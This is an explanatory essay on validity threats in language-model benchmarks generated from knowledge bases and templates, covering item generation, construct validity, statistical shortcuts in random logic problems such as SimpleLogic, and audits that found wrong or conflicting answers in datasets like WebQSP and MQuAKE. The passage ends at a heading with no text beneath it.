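# Validity threats in benchmarks generated from knowledge-base templates

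## How a knowledge base is turned into a test

A benchmark is a set of test questions and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare language models. People write some benchmarks by hand and generate many others with programs, usually from a knowledge base, which is a collection of facts stored in a fixed format. Wikidata, the structured companion to Wikipedia, is a well-known example. Its basic unit is the triple, a single fact in the form subject, relation, object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence).

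An ontology is a formal description of categories, their subtypes and their properties. Unlike a plain list of facts, it contains general rules from which further facts follow. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ontology for academic conferences in which Mary is a chair and "chair" is a subtype of "committee member". A reasoner, which is a program that draws logical consequences, can derive that Mary is a committee member without anyone entering that fact.

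The program turns a fact into a question using a template, which is a sentence or logical form with empty slots. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues included "[S] was born in [O]" among the templates they wrote for LAMA, an early test of what language models know (*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, 2019). Filling the first slot with Dante and leaving the second blank produces an item, which is one test question with its correct answer and any context.

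### From categories to a printed question

A small example shows the steps that most generators of reasoning tests share. Suppose an ontology has three nested categories, with sparrows inside birds and birds inside animals, and one individual named Otto.

The program first samples statements from the knowledge base. In this example it can take all of them, both category links and the fact that Otto is a sparrow. Real ontologies are too large for that. SNOMED CT, a medical ontology, contains over 350,000 axioms (formal statements). *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) draws 350 conclusions from it, spread over distances of 4 to 16 category links. Other generators make up their facts instead of using a knowledge base. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) used a program to generate small worlds of 1 to 16 facts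 and 1 to 9 rules, with names and adjectives from short lists.

Next comes the logical form, which is the skeleton of the argument before any words go in. Otto's looks like this:

∀x (A(x) → B(x)), ∀x (B(x) → C(x)), A(o) ⊢ C(o)

In English, the template reads "every A is a B, every B is a C, and o is an A, therefore o is a C". The proof has two hops, where a hop is one step of inference or lookup in a chain. Both hops use modus ponens, which leads from "every A is a B" and "o is an A" to "o is a B". The program then fills the slots with sparrow for A, bird for B, animal for C and Otto for o.

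A solver computes the label, or correct answer. It draws conclusions from the given statements until nothing new follows, then checks whether the statement in the question is among the results. "Otto is an animal" is among them, so its label is True. Many generators also negate some of their questions ("Otto is not an animal", label False) so that a model cannot score well by always giving the same answer.

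The solver can neither prove nor refute "Otto is brown", so the designer has to choose a convention for labeling such statements. Clark and colleagues used the closed-world assumption, which counts anything unproved as false. Under the open-world assumption, the label would be Unknown. The correct answer to the same item therefore depends on the convention, and a score means little unless the reader knows which one the designer chose.

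The program then adds distractors, which are statements that play no part in the proof. Without them, "animal" appears in only one rule, so a model could find that rule, check whether it contains a "not", and answer without connecting Otto to it. Saparov and He (2022), whose PrOntoQA generator makes items of this kind, found in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, could predict the labels almost perfectly without distractors. To prevent this, they added a rule that gives an unrelated category the opposite conclusion, such as "No tulip is an animal" in Otto's case. Yang and colleagues instead used axioms close in meaning to the conclusion, leaving out any that could help prove it.

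Finally the program prints the sentences, often in shuffled order and with some variation in wording ("all sparrows are birds", "every sparrow is a bird"). Since the logical form and the words are separate, it can print the same problem again with other words in the slots:

| Logical form | True content | Counterfactual content | Nonsense content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every A is a B | Every sparrow is a bird. | Every bird is a tulip. | Every brivet is a tolmer. |
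| Every B is a C | Every bird is an animal. | Every tulip is a sparrow. | Every tolmer is a quasp. |
| No D is a C (distractor) | No tulip is an animal. | No animal is a sparrow. | No dorvet is a quasp. |
| o is an A | Otto is a sparrow. | Otto is a bird. | Otto is a brivet. |
| Question: is o a C? | True or false: Otto is an animal. | True or false: Otto is a sparrow. | True or false: Otto is a quasp. |
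| First hop: o is a B | Otto is a bird. | Otto is a tulip. | Otto is a tolmer. |
| Second hop: o is a C | Otto is an animal. | Otto is a sparrow. | Otto is a quasp. |
| Label | True | True | True |

True content agrees with the real world. Counterfactual content uses real words in false statements, and nonsense content uses made-up words that nobody can know anything about in advance. The proof and the label are the same in every column because the solver uses only the letters. A language model uses the words, however, and anyone who knows that sparrows are animals can answer the true version without reading the rules. Answering the nonsense version requires the rules.

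### The range of tests

Fact completion is the oldest and simplest use of the method. The program removes the object from a triple, and the model supplies the missing object. Rule-reasoning questions state all the premises. In an example from Clark and colleagues, big people are rough and rough people are green, so Bob, who is big, must be green.

A multi-hop question joins two triples without naming the entity they share, called the bridge entity, which a reader has to find first. Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, made 192,606 questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia, including "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" Here the bridge entity is the company. Their program accepted a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs only if the paragraph about the film mentioned the company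 and did not mention the founder, and it mixed the pair with eight unrelated but similar paragraphs. For some questions it also used logical rules from a set of 28, such as the rule that a father's father is a grandfather.

The most formal tests start from ontologies written in OWL (Web Ontology Language), a standard format that reasoners can process directly. Yang and colleagues gave models a set of axioms and a conclusion, and had them pick out the axioms that prove it and write the proof. *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) presents multiple-choice questions in which a reasoner checks the wrong options too.

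### Why researchers build tests this way

One reason to generate a test automatically is to save expert labor. FOLIO, a set of 1,435 logic problems that experts checked by hand, took about 980 hours of expert annotation, according to Vaidya and colleagues. A generator can produce that many items almost at once, and a solver can label them. The solver can also identify the axioms behind each label. The answer key of Yang and colleagues includes a justification for each conclusion, which is a set of axioms that entails the conclusion but would no longer do so if any axiom were removed. This let them grade the model's choice of premises separately from its derivation.

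Designers can also set the difficulty exactly. In 2022, Saparov and He used proofs of 1, 3 and 5 hops. Their generator is still in use, and *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a version that builds a chain of exactly k + 1 concepts, so the only proof has k steps, with k as high as 64. A natural text that needs 64 steps would be hard to find, and two texts that differ only in the number of steps would be even harder to find.

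Of the reasons for generating tests, avoiding contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text, has grown most in importance. *BeyondBench* (2025) argues that scores on fixed public tests can reflect memorised solutions, and that newly generated problems avoid this. However, a new item may still be familiar to the model.

A new item can still test familiar material. The fact about Dante's birthplace is all over the web, even if a program words the question in a new way. Clark and colleagues trained their models on about 70,000 examples from the same generator that produced the test, so the style of problem was familiar even though no test problem was a repeat.

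### What a score is evidence of

If the solver and the templates work, a computed label guarantees that the answer follows from the printed statements, but it doesn't show that a correct answer is evidence of reasoning. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people, because reasoning can't be measured directly, as height can. They call such an ability a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its makers name. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its scores support claims about the thing of interest. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. On the modern view, which *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces to Samuel Messick, the named kinds of validity are different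 sources of evidence for construct validity.

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent all the important parts of an ability. Otto's item uses one rule of inference. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that psychologists treat reasoning as a pattern across many narrower tasks, including solving syllogisms, continuing sequences and planning multiple steps. A test made only of category chains might measure chaining well and still leave out most of what people mean by reasoning.

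A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores on tests of something else. If the true version of Otto's item ranked models just as a trivia quiz does, there would be reason to suspect that it measures knowledge.

That suspicion is hard to dismiss for current benchmarks in general. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight unsuitable benchmarks, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, and the main findings held for models from before and after October 2024. In a separate comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly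 as a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two tests may therefore agree partly because both use true-or-false questions. The agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks does not prove that they measure the same thing, since a general ability could raise scores on both, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that.

Criterion validity is the extent to which a test score predicts the outcomes it should. In Freiesleben's example, a firm chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, so the score ought to predict how well the model fills in tax forms. When an expected correlation doesn't appear, either the test or the theory of the ability behind it may be wrong. Freiesleben thinks the benchmark should usually be suspected first, which seems right given how little checking most benchmarks get.

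Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Of all the papers, 40.7% relied at least partly on constructed tasks, a category broader than templated tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but that figure is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also rough, because agreement on the 46 papers that two people coded averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

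Tests that a program writes from templates face four main threats to validity. The most obvious is a wrong label, because a solver cannot detect that the knowledge base is out of date or lists only one of a company's three founders. The second is shortcuts, which lead to the correct answer without the reasoning the designer intended. Some are lexical cues, meaning words, names or phrasings that give the answer away, and others are statistical features such as the number of rules in the item. The third is content, since familiar facts can help a model and false premises can hinder it even when the logic stays the same. The fourth remains even if the other three are fixed, because success on chains of invented terms such as "brivet" and "tolmer" may not predict how well a model reasons about natural text, where many premises are unstated.

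## Why randomly generated logic problems leak their answers

Statistical features are easiest to study in a test that uses very little language, because wording and world knowledge are less likely to interfere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built such a test, SimpleLogic, for *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Clark and colleagues had reported near-perfect scores on similar items, which suggested that a language model could learn to reason from examples. Zhang and colleagues also got near-perfect scores, but the scores fell sharply when they changed how the program generated its random items.

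### SimpleLogic

Every SimpleLogic item lists some facts and rules about a person called Alice and asks whether one more statement about her follows. The rules are definite clauses, which have the form "if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then B". A definite clause has exactly one conclusion and contains no "not" or "or". A fact is a definite clause with no conditions.

Suppose the only fact is that Alice is kind, and the rules are "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and brave, then proud". The query is whether Alice is proud. The solver uses forward chaining, which in each round applies every rule whose conditions already hold. Here it adds "calm" and stops, because nothing establishes "brave". SimpleLogic uses the closed-world assumption, so the label is False.

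Each item has 5 to 30 predicates, which in this test are adjectives that may or may not apply to Alice. It has at least one fact, at most four rules per predicate, and one to three conditions in each rule. The adjectives come from a list of 150 and their meanings don't matter, so a rule may lead from "tender" to "hypocritical". An item's depth ranges from 0 to 6. For a true query, depth is the number of steps in the shallowest proof. For a false query, it is roughly how far a solver must search before every possible proof has failed.

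Reasoning with unrestricted propositional rules can take a computer impractically long, but when the rules are definite clauses, the time forward chaining needs grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

### A network that solves every item

These experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, but its small size would not explain a failure. Zhang and colleagues proved by construction that, for a BERT with n layers, some setting of the weights solves every SimpleLogic item of up to n − 2 steps.

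The first layer of their construction packs each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true. Each slot holds a truth value and a signature, a list of numbers that distinguishes one predicate from all the others.

Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. It uses attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, to match every condition with the conclusions that have the same signature and to copy over their truth values. Attention is never perfectly sharp, so the copied value lies between 0.8 and 1 for a proved condition and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved one. The layer then adds the three values to get a sum s and computes

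10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If even one fails, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The rule therefore fires exactly when it should. The last layer does one more round and passes on the truth value of the query.

BERT-base, the version they used, has 12 layers, enough for ten steps, and SimpleLogic needs only six. They also built a working model with these weights, and it answered every item correctly.

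The proof shows that good weights exist, but not whether training will find them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a later demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, one of SimpleLogic's makers, that a transformer that starts with perfect weights for a logic problem can lose them when it trains on instances of that problem.

Training items beyond a network's capacity can also lead it to learn shortcuts. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies networks trained to tell whether two points in a graph are connected. A network with L layers can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ links, and if too many training graphs contain longer distances, it relies on a heuristic instead of the proper algorithm. Leaving out those graphs reduces the problem. Limited capacity does not explain the shortcuts BERT learned on SimpleLogic,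 because even the deepest training items were well within its capacity.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Logical entailment is monotone, meaning that an extra fact or rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse. If a program writes rules at random, an item with many rules is therefore more likely to have a provable query than an item with few, and a model can beat chance by counting rules.

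A formula from an unrelated line of research shows how strong this effect can be. Moore, Istrate and colleagues, in *A Continuous-Discontinuous Second-Order Transition in the Satisfiability of Random Horn-SAT Formulas*, worked out what share of statements becomes provable in very large random problems made of definite clauses. Let f be the share of statements given as facts, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the numbers of rules with one, two and three conditions, each divided by the number of statements. The provable share t is then the smallest positive solution of

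1 − t = (1 − f) × exp(−(r₁t + r₂t² + r₃t³)).

The left side is the chance that a statement is unprovable. A statement is unprovable when it is not a given fact (the factor 1 − f) and every rule that concludes it has at least one unprovable condition (the exponential). A rule with two conditions fires with probability t², because both conditions must be provable.

Solving the equation with 20% of statements given as facts produces these values:

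| Rules per statement | Conditions per rule | Share of statements provable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% |
| 1 | equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 | 31% |
| 2 | equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 | 74% |
| 4 | equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 | 98% |
| 2 | always 1 | 86% |
| 2 | always 2 | 70% |
| 2 | always 3 | 22% |

SimpleLogic items are too small for the formula to be exact, but they follow the same pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' first dataset, 49.9% of the items with 38 rules were labeled True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

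The last three rows of the table show a second feature, which works in the opposite direction. A rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy, so long rules make a query less likely to be provable. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the branching factor:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

A rule's length is its number of conditions plus one for its conclusion, and each fact has length one. The branching factor is the average length of an item's facts and rules. The item about Alice's pride has one fact and two rules, of lengths 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (1 + 5) / (1 + 2) = 2. In the paper's data, the share of True labels fell as the branching factor rose. Extra facts may explain part of this pattern, since they lower the branching factor and also make more statements provable.

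A neural network can pick up any regularity that helps it fit the labels, including combinations of features that nobody has named. Designers can check the features that come to mind, but few people would think of the branching factor as a clue.

### Two ways to draw the same problems

Giving every possible SimpleLogic item the same chance of being sampled would produce almost only large problems, because there are vastly more ways to write a large problem than a small one. Zhang and colleagues calculated that more than 99.99% of the items would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. They therefore used two other samplers, each of which can produce every item in the space.

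Rule-priority sampling first sets the numbers of predicates, rules and facts so that problems vary in size. It then fills in the rules and facts at random, draws a random query, and runs forward chaining to find the label.

Label-priority sampling assigns True or False to the predicates and arranges them in layers before it generates any rules or facts. Each predicate above the bottom layer then gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same truth value as the predicate. The program then adds random rules, rejecting any that would derive a false conclusion from true conditions. The true predicates in the bottom layer become the facts.

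Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 items from each sampler, 80,000 at each depth, and fine-tuned BERT (trained the existing model further) on most of them. The table shows the percentage of unseen items that the model answered correctly. "Altered label-priority" is a version of the second sampler whose items have more alternative proofs on average.

| Training items | Test items | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
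|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when the rule-priority model was tested on label-priority items. A model that had learned forward chaining would have scored the same in every row, because the correct procedure does not depend on the sampler. Even after training on both kinds, which had seemed to fix the problem, the slight change to the second sampler lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55.2%.

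Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The label-priority model fits this conclusion, since it was close to chance on rule-priority items of depth 2. The conclusion may be a little too sweeping for the rule-priority model, which was still 99.3% correct on label-priority items of the same depth and might have chained a couple of steps properly before guessing.

Training on items from the whole problem space was not enough, and György and colleagues use a much simpler task to explain how this can happen. A model must learn to tell whether one 20-digit binary number is greater than or equal to another. The rule "strictly greater" gives the same answer unless the two numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in a million. By their bound, no learning method can reliably distinguish the two rules with fewer than about 524,000 random examples. A model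 that learned the wrong rule would still score about 99.9999% on a random test.

The same thing can happen with any two procedures that rarely disagree on the training items. A high score on more items from the same sampler can't show which procedure was used, but a different sampler may produce items on which the two disagree.

### What it costs to balance a feature

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data. For each number of rules up to 80, half the items were labeled True and half False. They kept the dataset's total size and its distribution of rule counts the same.

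On label-priority items of depth 6, the model trained on balanced data scored 68.1%, up from 57.3%, so the rule count accounted for some of the errors. But the same model scored 94.4% on balanced items of that depth, and the rule count doesn't explain the remaining gap of 26 points.

They also tested the original model on the balanced items, where its accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They argue that only its use of the rule count can explain the drop. Harder items probably played a part too, because balancing raises the proportion of false queries among items with many rules, and those queries take more searching. The model trained on balanced data also did worse on the balanced items than on the original ones, by 2.6 points, so the rule count perhaps explains 4 or 5 of the 7 points.

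Balancing works by throwing items away, and the cost is easy to derive. Suppose a share p of the items with some feature value have the label True, where p is more than one half. The False items are then the scarce ones, with a share of 1 − p. In a balanced set of the original size, they have to make up one half. If the program generates k times as many items as it will keep, it gets enough False ones when k(1 − p) = 1/2, so

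k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

Of the 2,322 items with 80 rules, 92.7% were True and only about 170 were False. Keeping an equal number of True items would leave about 340 in total. To produce 2,322 balanced items, the program would have to generate nearly 16,000, about 6.9 times as many.

The formula also reproduces the figures that Zhang and colleagues report for balancing several features together:

| Items with | Share True (p) | 1 / (2(1 − p)) | Reported multiple |
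|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The small difference in the first row comes from rounding p. Each added feature makes the label more predictable, and the work required rises steeply as p approaches 1. These figures are minimums because they cover only one combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided.

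### How far the cost argument reaches

Zhang and colleagues call it computationally infeasible to remove all the statistical features, but they base this on computing time and do not prove it. Three multiples for one combination of values are thin evidence of exponential growth. The computing time for a single feature was also hardly prohibitive. Balancing the rule count up to 80 took 20 hours on a 40-core computer, and they estimated that going up to 110 would take more than 200 hours.

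More importantly, their estimate assumes that the program picks the query at random and discards surplus items afterwards. The program could instead work out which statements are provable, then choose one true query and one false query for the same facts and rules. Both items would have the same number of facts, number of rules and branching factor. No statistic of the facts and rules alone, including the three features in the cost table, could then predict the label.

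This method also has to generate extra problems, because it skips those in which every statement is provable, but it needs far fewer than discarding surplus items does. Suppose 98% of statements are provable in problems with 30 statements. If the statements were independent of one another, about 45% of the problems would contain at least one unprovable statement, so the program would have to generate a little over twice as many problems as it keeps. Discarding surplus items would require generating 25 times as many as are kept.

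Some later generators do something similar. *RobustLR* (2022) uses a modified label-priority sampler and checks that each set of facts and rules has a similar number of statements for each label. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) chooses a provable query half the time.

Any feature that connects the query to the rules can still leak the answer. One example is the number of rules that conclude the query. In the random problems from the earlier table with two rules per statement and mixed lengths, a query that is not a given fact is never provable if no rule concludes it. By the reasoning behind Moore and colleagues' formula, it is provable about 57% of the time if one rule concludes it, 81% if two do and 92% if three do. A model could therefore do well just by counting these rules, which is a small part of full forward chaining.

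*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a leak of this kind. It generates arguments from seven forms of inference, and the task is to judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. For true and false items, the query is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its wording appears in the text. For uncertain items, the program takes a sentence from elsewhere. A simple rule that looks for the query in the text and checks for negating phrases gets 71.8% right without any deduction, compared with 35.0% for always giving the most common answer.

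Zhang and colleagues call statistical features "inherent", which seems too strong for any particular feature. For example, a careful designer can easily keep the number of rules from predicting the answer. Their broader worry is more convincing, because removing every feature a designer can list still leaves the ones nobody has thought of.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

BERT learned its shortcuts from hundreds of thousands of labelled items. Most current models instead answer questions from a prompt without any training on the benchmark, so they could not have learned that the answer in this dataset is usually True when a problem has 80 rules.

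A prompted model could still pick up the pattern from worked examples in the prompt, though a handful of examples gives little evidence of such a correlation. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M. et al., 2025) tested models on SimpleLogic-style items with no examples and then with five. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average.

A more serious possibility is that the model was already trained on similar data. The SimpleLogic code is public, and anyone can use such a generator to produce training data in bulk. A model trained on a few million of these items would be in much the same position as BERT. Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model was trained on such data.

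A model can use some shortcuts without special training because they are sensible guesses. For example, if a text never mentions the thing in the question, "uncertain" is a natural answer, and in JustLogic it is usually the right one. But it's hard to see why a model would use the branching factor without having learned from labelled items that it helps predict the answer.

### Results on newer models

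György and colleagues repeated the sampler test in 2025 with a newer type of model, a decoder-only transformer, which writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They trained two versions on rule-priority items, one to answer directly and the other to write out each step of forward chaining first. The version that wrote out its steps scored a perfect 1.0 on rule-priority items and 0.999 on label-priority items. The direct version did much worse on both.

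The shortcut problem in the 2022 result came partly from how Zhang and colleagues trained BERT. The model had to do all its reasoning in a single pass and learned only from final labels, so many different procedures fitted its training data. Training on written steps teaches the procedure itself, and each step is simple. The random items made shortcuts available, but training on the same items with written steps mostly avoided them.

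However, written steps did not make the model fully general. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers in a similar way, on items with balanced labels, and then replaced some symbols with tokens that never appeared in training. The models did well with familiar symbols, but the standard design failed when even one symbol was new.

The failure occurred because the models had learned never to write the unused tokens, and because training had pushed their internal representations so close together that the models could hardly distinguish them. It did not come from a statistical feature of the items. Changing the design to make copying easier, training on a wide variety of symbols, and keeping the representations fixed solved most of the problem. Large models usually process an invented word such as "brivet" as a series of familiar pieces, so this failure may not carry over to them.

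The clearest results for prompted models come from Roy and colleagues, whose items went up to depth 11. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, answered 100% of the items correctly, Claude Opus 4.1 93% and GPT-4.1 64%. A perfect score is informative because statistical features almost never determine the answer completely. A shortcut that worked 99% of the time would have missed about 36 of the test's 3,600 items.

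Claude Opus 4.1 fell to 65% when random character strings replaced the ordinary words. Statistical features can't explain that drop, because changing the vocabulary didn't change the number of facts or rules.

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in a different kind of random problem, 3-SAT. Each constraint in a 3-SAT problem lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the task is to find variable values that satisfy every constraint. A solution almost always exists when there are few constraints per variable and almost never exists when there are many, so the ratio of constraints to variables predicts the answer, except near a threshold of about 4.27.

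Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to about 10% near the threshold when they had to produce a solution. Models that rely on the ratio would be expected to show this drop, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut because problems near the threshold are also harder, and conventional solvers take the most time on them. DeepSeek R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy problems. It was also almost perfect on random Horn-SAT, which is essentially the logic of SimpleLogic, and showed no dip near the threshold.

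None of these studies gave a prompted model matching sets of rule-priority and label-priority items, which would be the most direct repeat of the 2022 test. Chen and colleagues did something close to it with JustLogic, by rescoring each model on only those items that the simple word-matching rule gets wrong:

| | All items | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
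| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5 lost 5.6 points, while the two older models lost about 15 each. Some of the loss may come from the mix of items rather than from word-matching. The rule rarely fails on uncertain items, so the second column consists mostly of true and false items, on which every model in the study scored lower. The 18 human participants did slightly better where the rule failed, although they answered only seven questions each.

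## What audits of the questions found

Several groups have audited benchmark questions since 2024, and for two of the most widely used tests, they rejected about half of the answers they checked. The label on a question about the real world can be no more accurate than the knowledge base behind it, so someone has to read the questions to find out how accurate that is. Logic puzzles about made-up rules avoid this problem because they contain no facts to get wrong, so a working solver always labels them correctly.

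### How errors get from a knowledge base into a test

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected many of the clearest examples in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. In KG-RAG, a language model looks up facts in a knowledge base before it answers.

Some answers in WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in the knowledge base Freebase, are wrong. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", the listed answer is 2005. Others are out of date. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Freebase has had no maintenance since that year, so nobody will correct the entry at its source.

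A knowledge base can also contain only one of several correct answers. GraphQuestions includes a question about which heraldic supporters are on the British coat of arms, but it lists only the lion as an answer, so a model that answers "unicorn" is marked wrong.

Some errors appear only when the program prints the question. Inside a knowledge base every entity has its own identifier, but people reading the question mostly see names. One question in KQA Pro, another of the sets, asks whether Bristol or Jerusalem has the lower elevation above sea level. The entry behind "Jerusalem" is a musician, and several cities share the name Bristol.

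### An audit of 16 question sets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked over 1,000 items from 16 question sets. Two annotators reviewed each item separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. On average they judged 57% of the answers correct, but the sets varied widely:

| Question set | Knowledge base | Items checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Freebase | 100 | 52% |
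| CWQ | Freebase | 300 | 49.33% |
| MetaQA | WikiMovies | 60 | 20% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 60 | 30% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 60 | 45% |
| KQA Pro | Wikidata and part of Freebase | 60 | 66.67% |
| FreeBaseQA | Freebase | 60 | 98.67% |

A sample of 60 has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points, so small differences between sets may be due to chance. The margins for WebQSP and CWQ are about 10 and 6 points. These two sets matter most, because around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 used one or both to evaluate KG-RAG systems.

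Templates are not the only cause of the errors. WebQSP's questions came from real searches, through Google's search suggestions, and paid workers supplied the answers. This is why the dataset includes "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?", which has no factual answer. For CWQ, a program built more complicated queries from WebQSP, and crowdworkers then reworded them. This added new kinds of error. One CWQ question asks for the time zone of a place it has already described as being on Central Western time, and its label lists three forms of government. Even so, CWQ did only about 3 points worse than WebQSP, which is well within the margin of error, so much of the trouble was probably already in WebQSP.

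The audit judged answers by whether they were correct in 2025. Humala was once president, and a system that looks up the answer in Freebase may still find that entry. The label is therefore adequate for measuring how well a system searches Freebase, but not for measuring whether its answers are true, because a model with newer knowledge is marked wrong.

Scoring rules also add errors. WebQSP's answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so a scorer that requires an exact match rejects "Australian dollar". Other scorers are too lenient. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined the official code for RoG and GNN-RAG, two well-known systems. The systems' papers describe a measure based on the top-ranked answer, but the code accepts any output that contains the expected answer.

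### Facts that conflict once combined

A set of items can also be flawed when each item is fine by itself. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests knowledge editing, or changing a fact in a language model without retraining it. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to who is married to the prime minister. Its makers built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, altered at least one fact in each chain, and worked out the new answer. To reduce costs, most researchers use a random subset of 3,000 items.

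Items can conflict because researchers apply many items' edits at once. One item makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen. Another item's chain also includes Haasan's citizenship, but its answer key assumes his real one. An editing method that correctly applies the first change will therefore get the second item wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found that such conflicts broke 998 of the 3,000 answers. They removed those items, and their clean version kept 2,002. A fuller audit by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, reached the same count. The two groups share two members, but the count is mechanical and leaves little to judgement. Zhong's group also showed how the conflicts build up as more items are edited together:

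| Items edited together | Items with a broken answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 265 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 619 | 31% |
| 3,000 | 998 | 33% |

The same audit found that, with 100 edits in place, 67% of the items in this subset have broken answers, as do 76% of those in a companion set about real changes over time. These figures count items that researchers did not edit, so they do not apply to most published evaluations, which score only the edited items. Scoring the unedited items is still useful, because a method could apply every edit and ruin the model's other knowledge. Zhong and colleagues found that existing methods often retrieve an irrelevant edit when a question depends on an unedited fact.

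In 672 of the 3,000 items, all three wordings of the question, which a language model wrote from the triples, leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain goes from Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but the printed question is "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" Changing the employer would change the answer key without changing the answer to the question as printed. There are also a few direct contradictions, such as edits that name both Nintendo and Fiat as the producer of the Ford Mustang.

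Wang and colleagues cut the set from 3,000 items to 2,002 by deleting bad ones, which lowered the average chain from 3.0 hops to 2.7. The deleted items therefore averaged about 3.6 hops. Long chains are more likely to be deleted because they pass through more facts that another item might edit. As a result, scores on the clean version are not directly comparable with scores on the original. Zhong and colleagues instead repaired items and kept the set at its original size, and the *MQuAKE* team corrected its subset in September 2024.

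### Answers from one source, evidence from another

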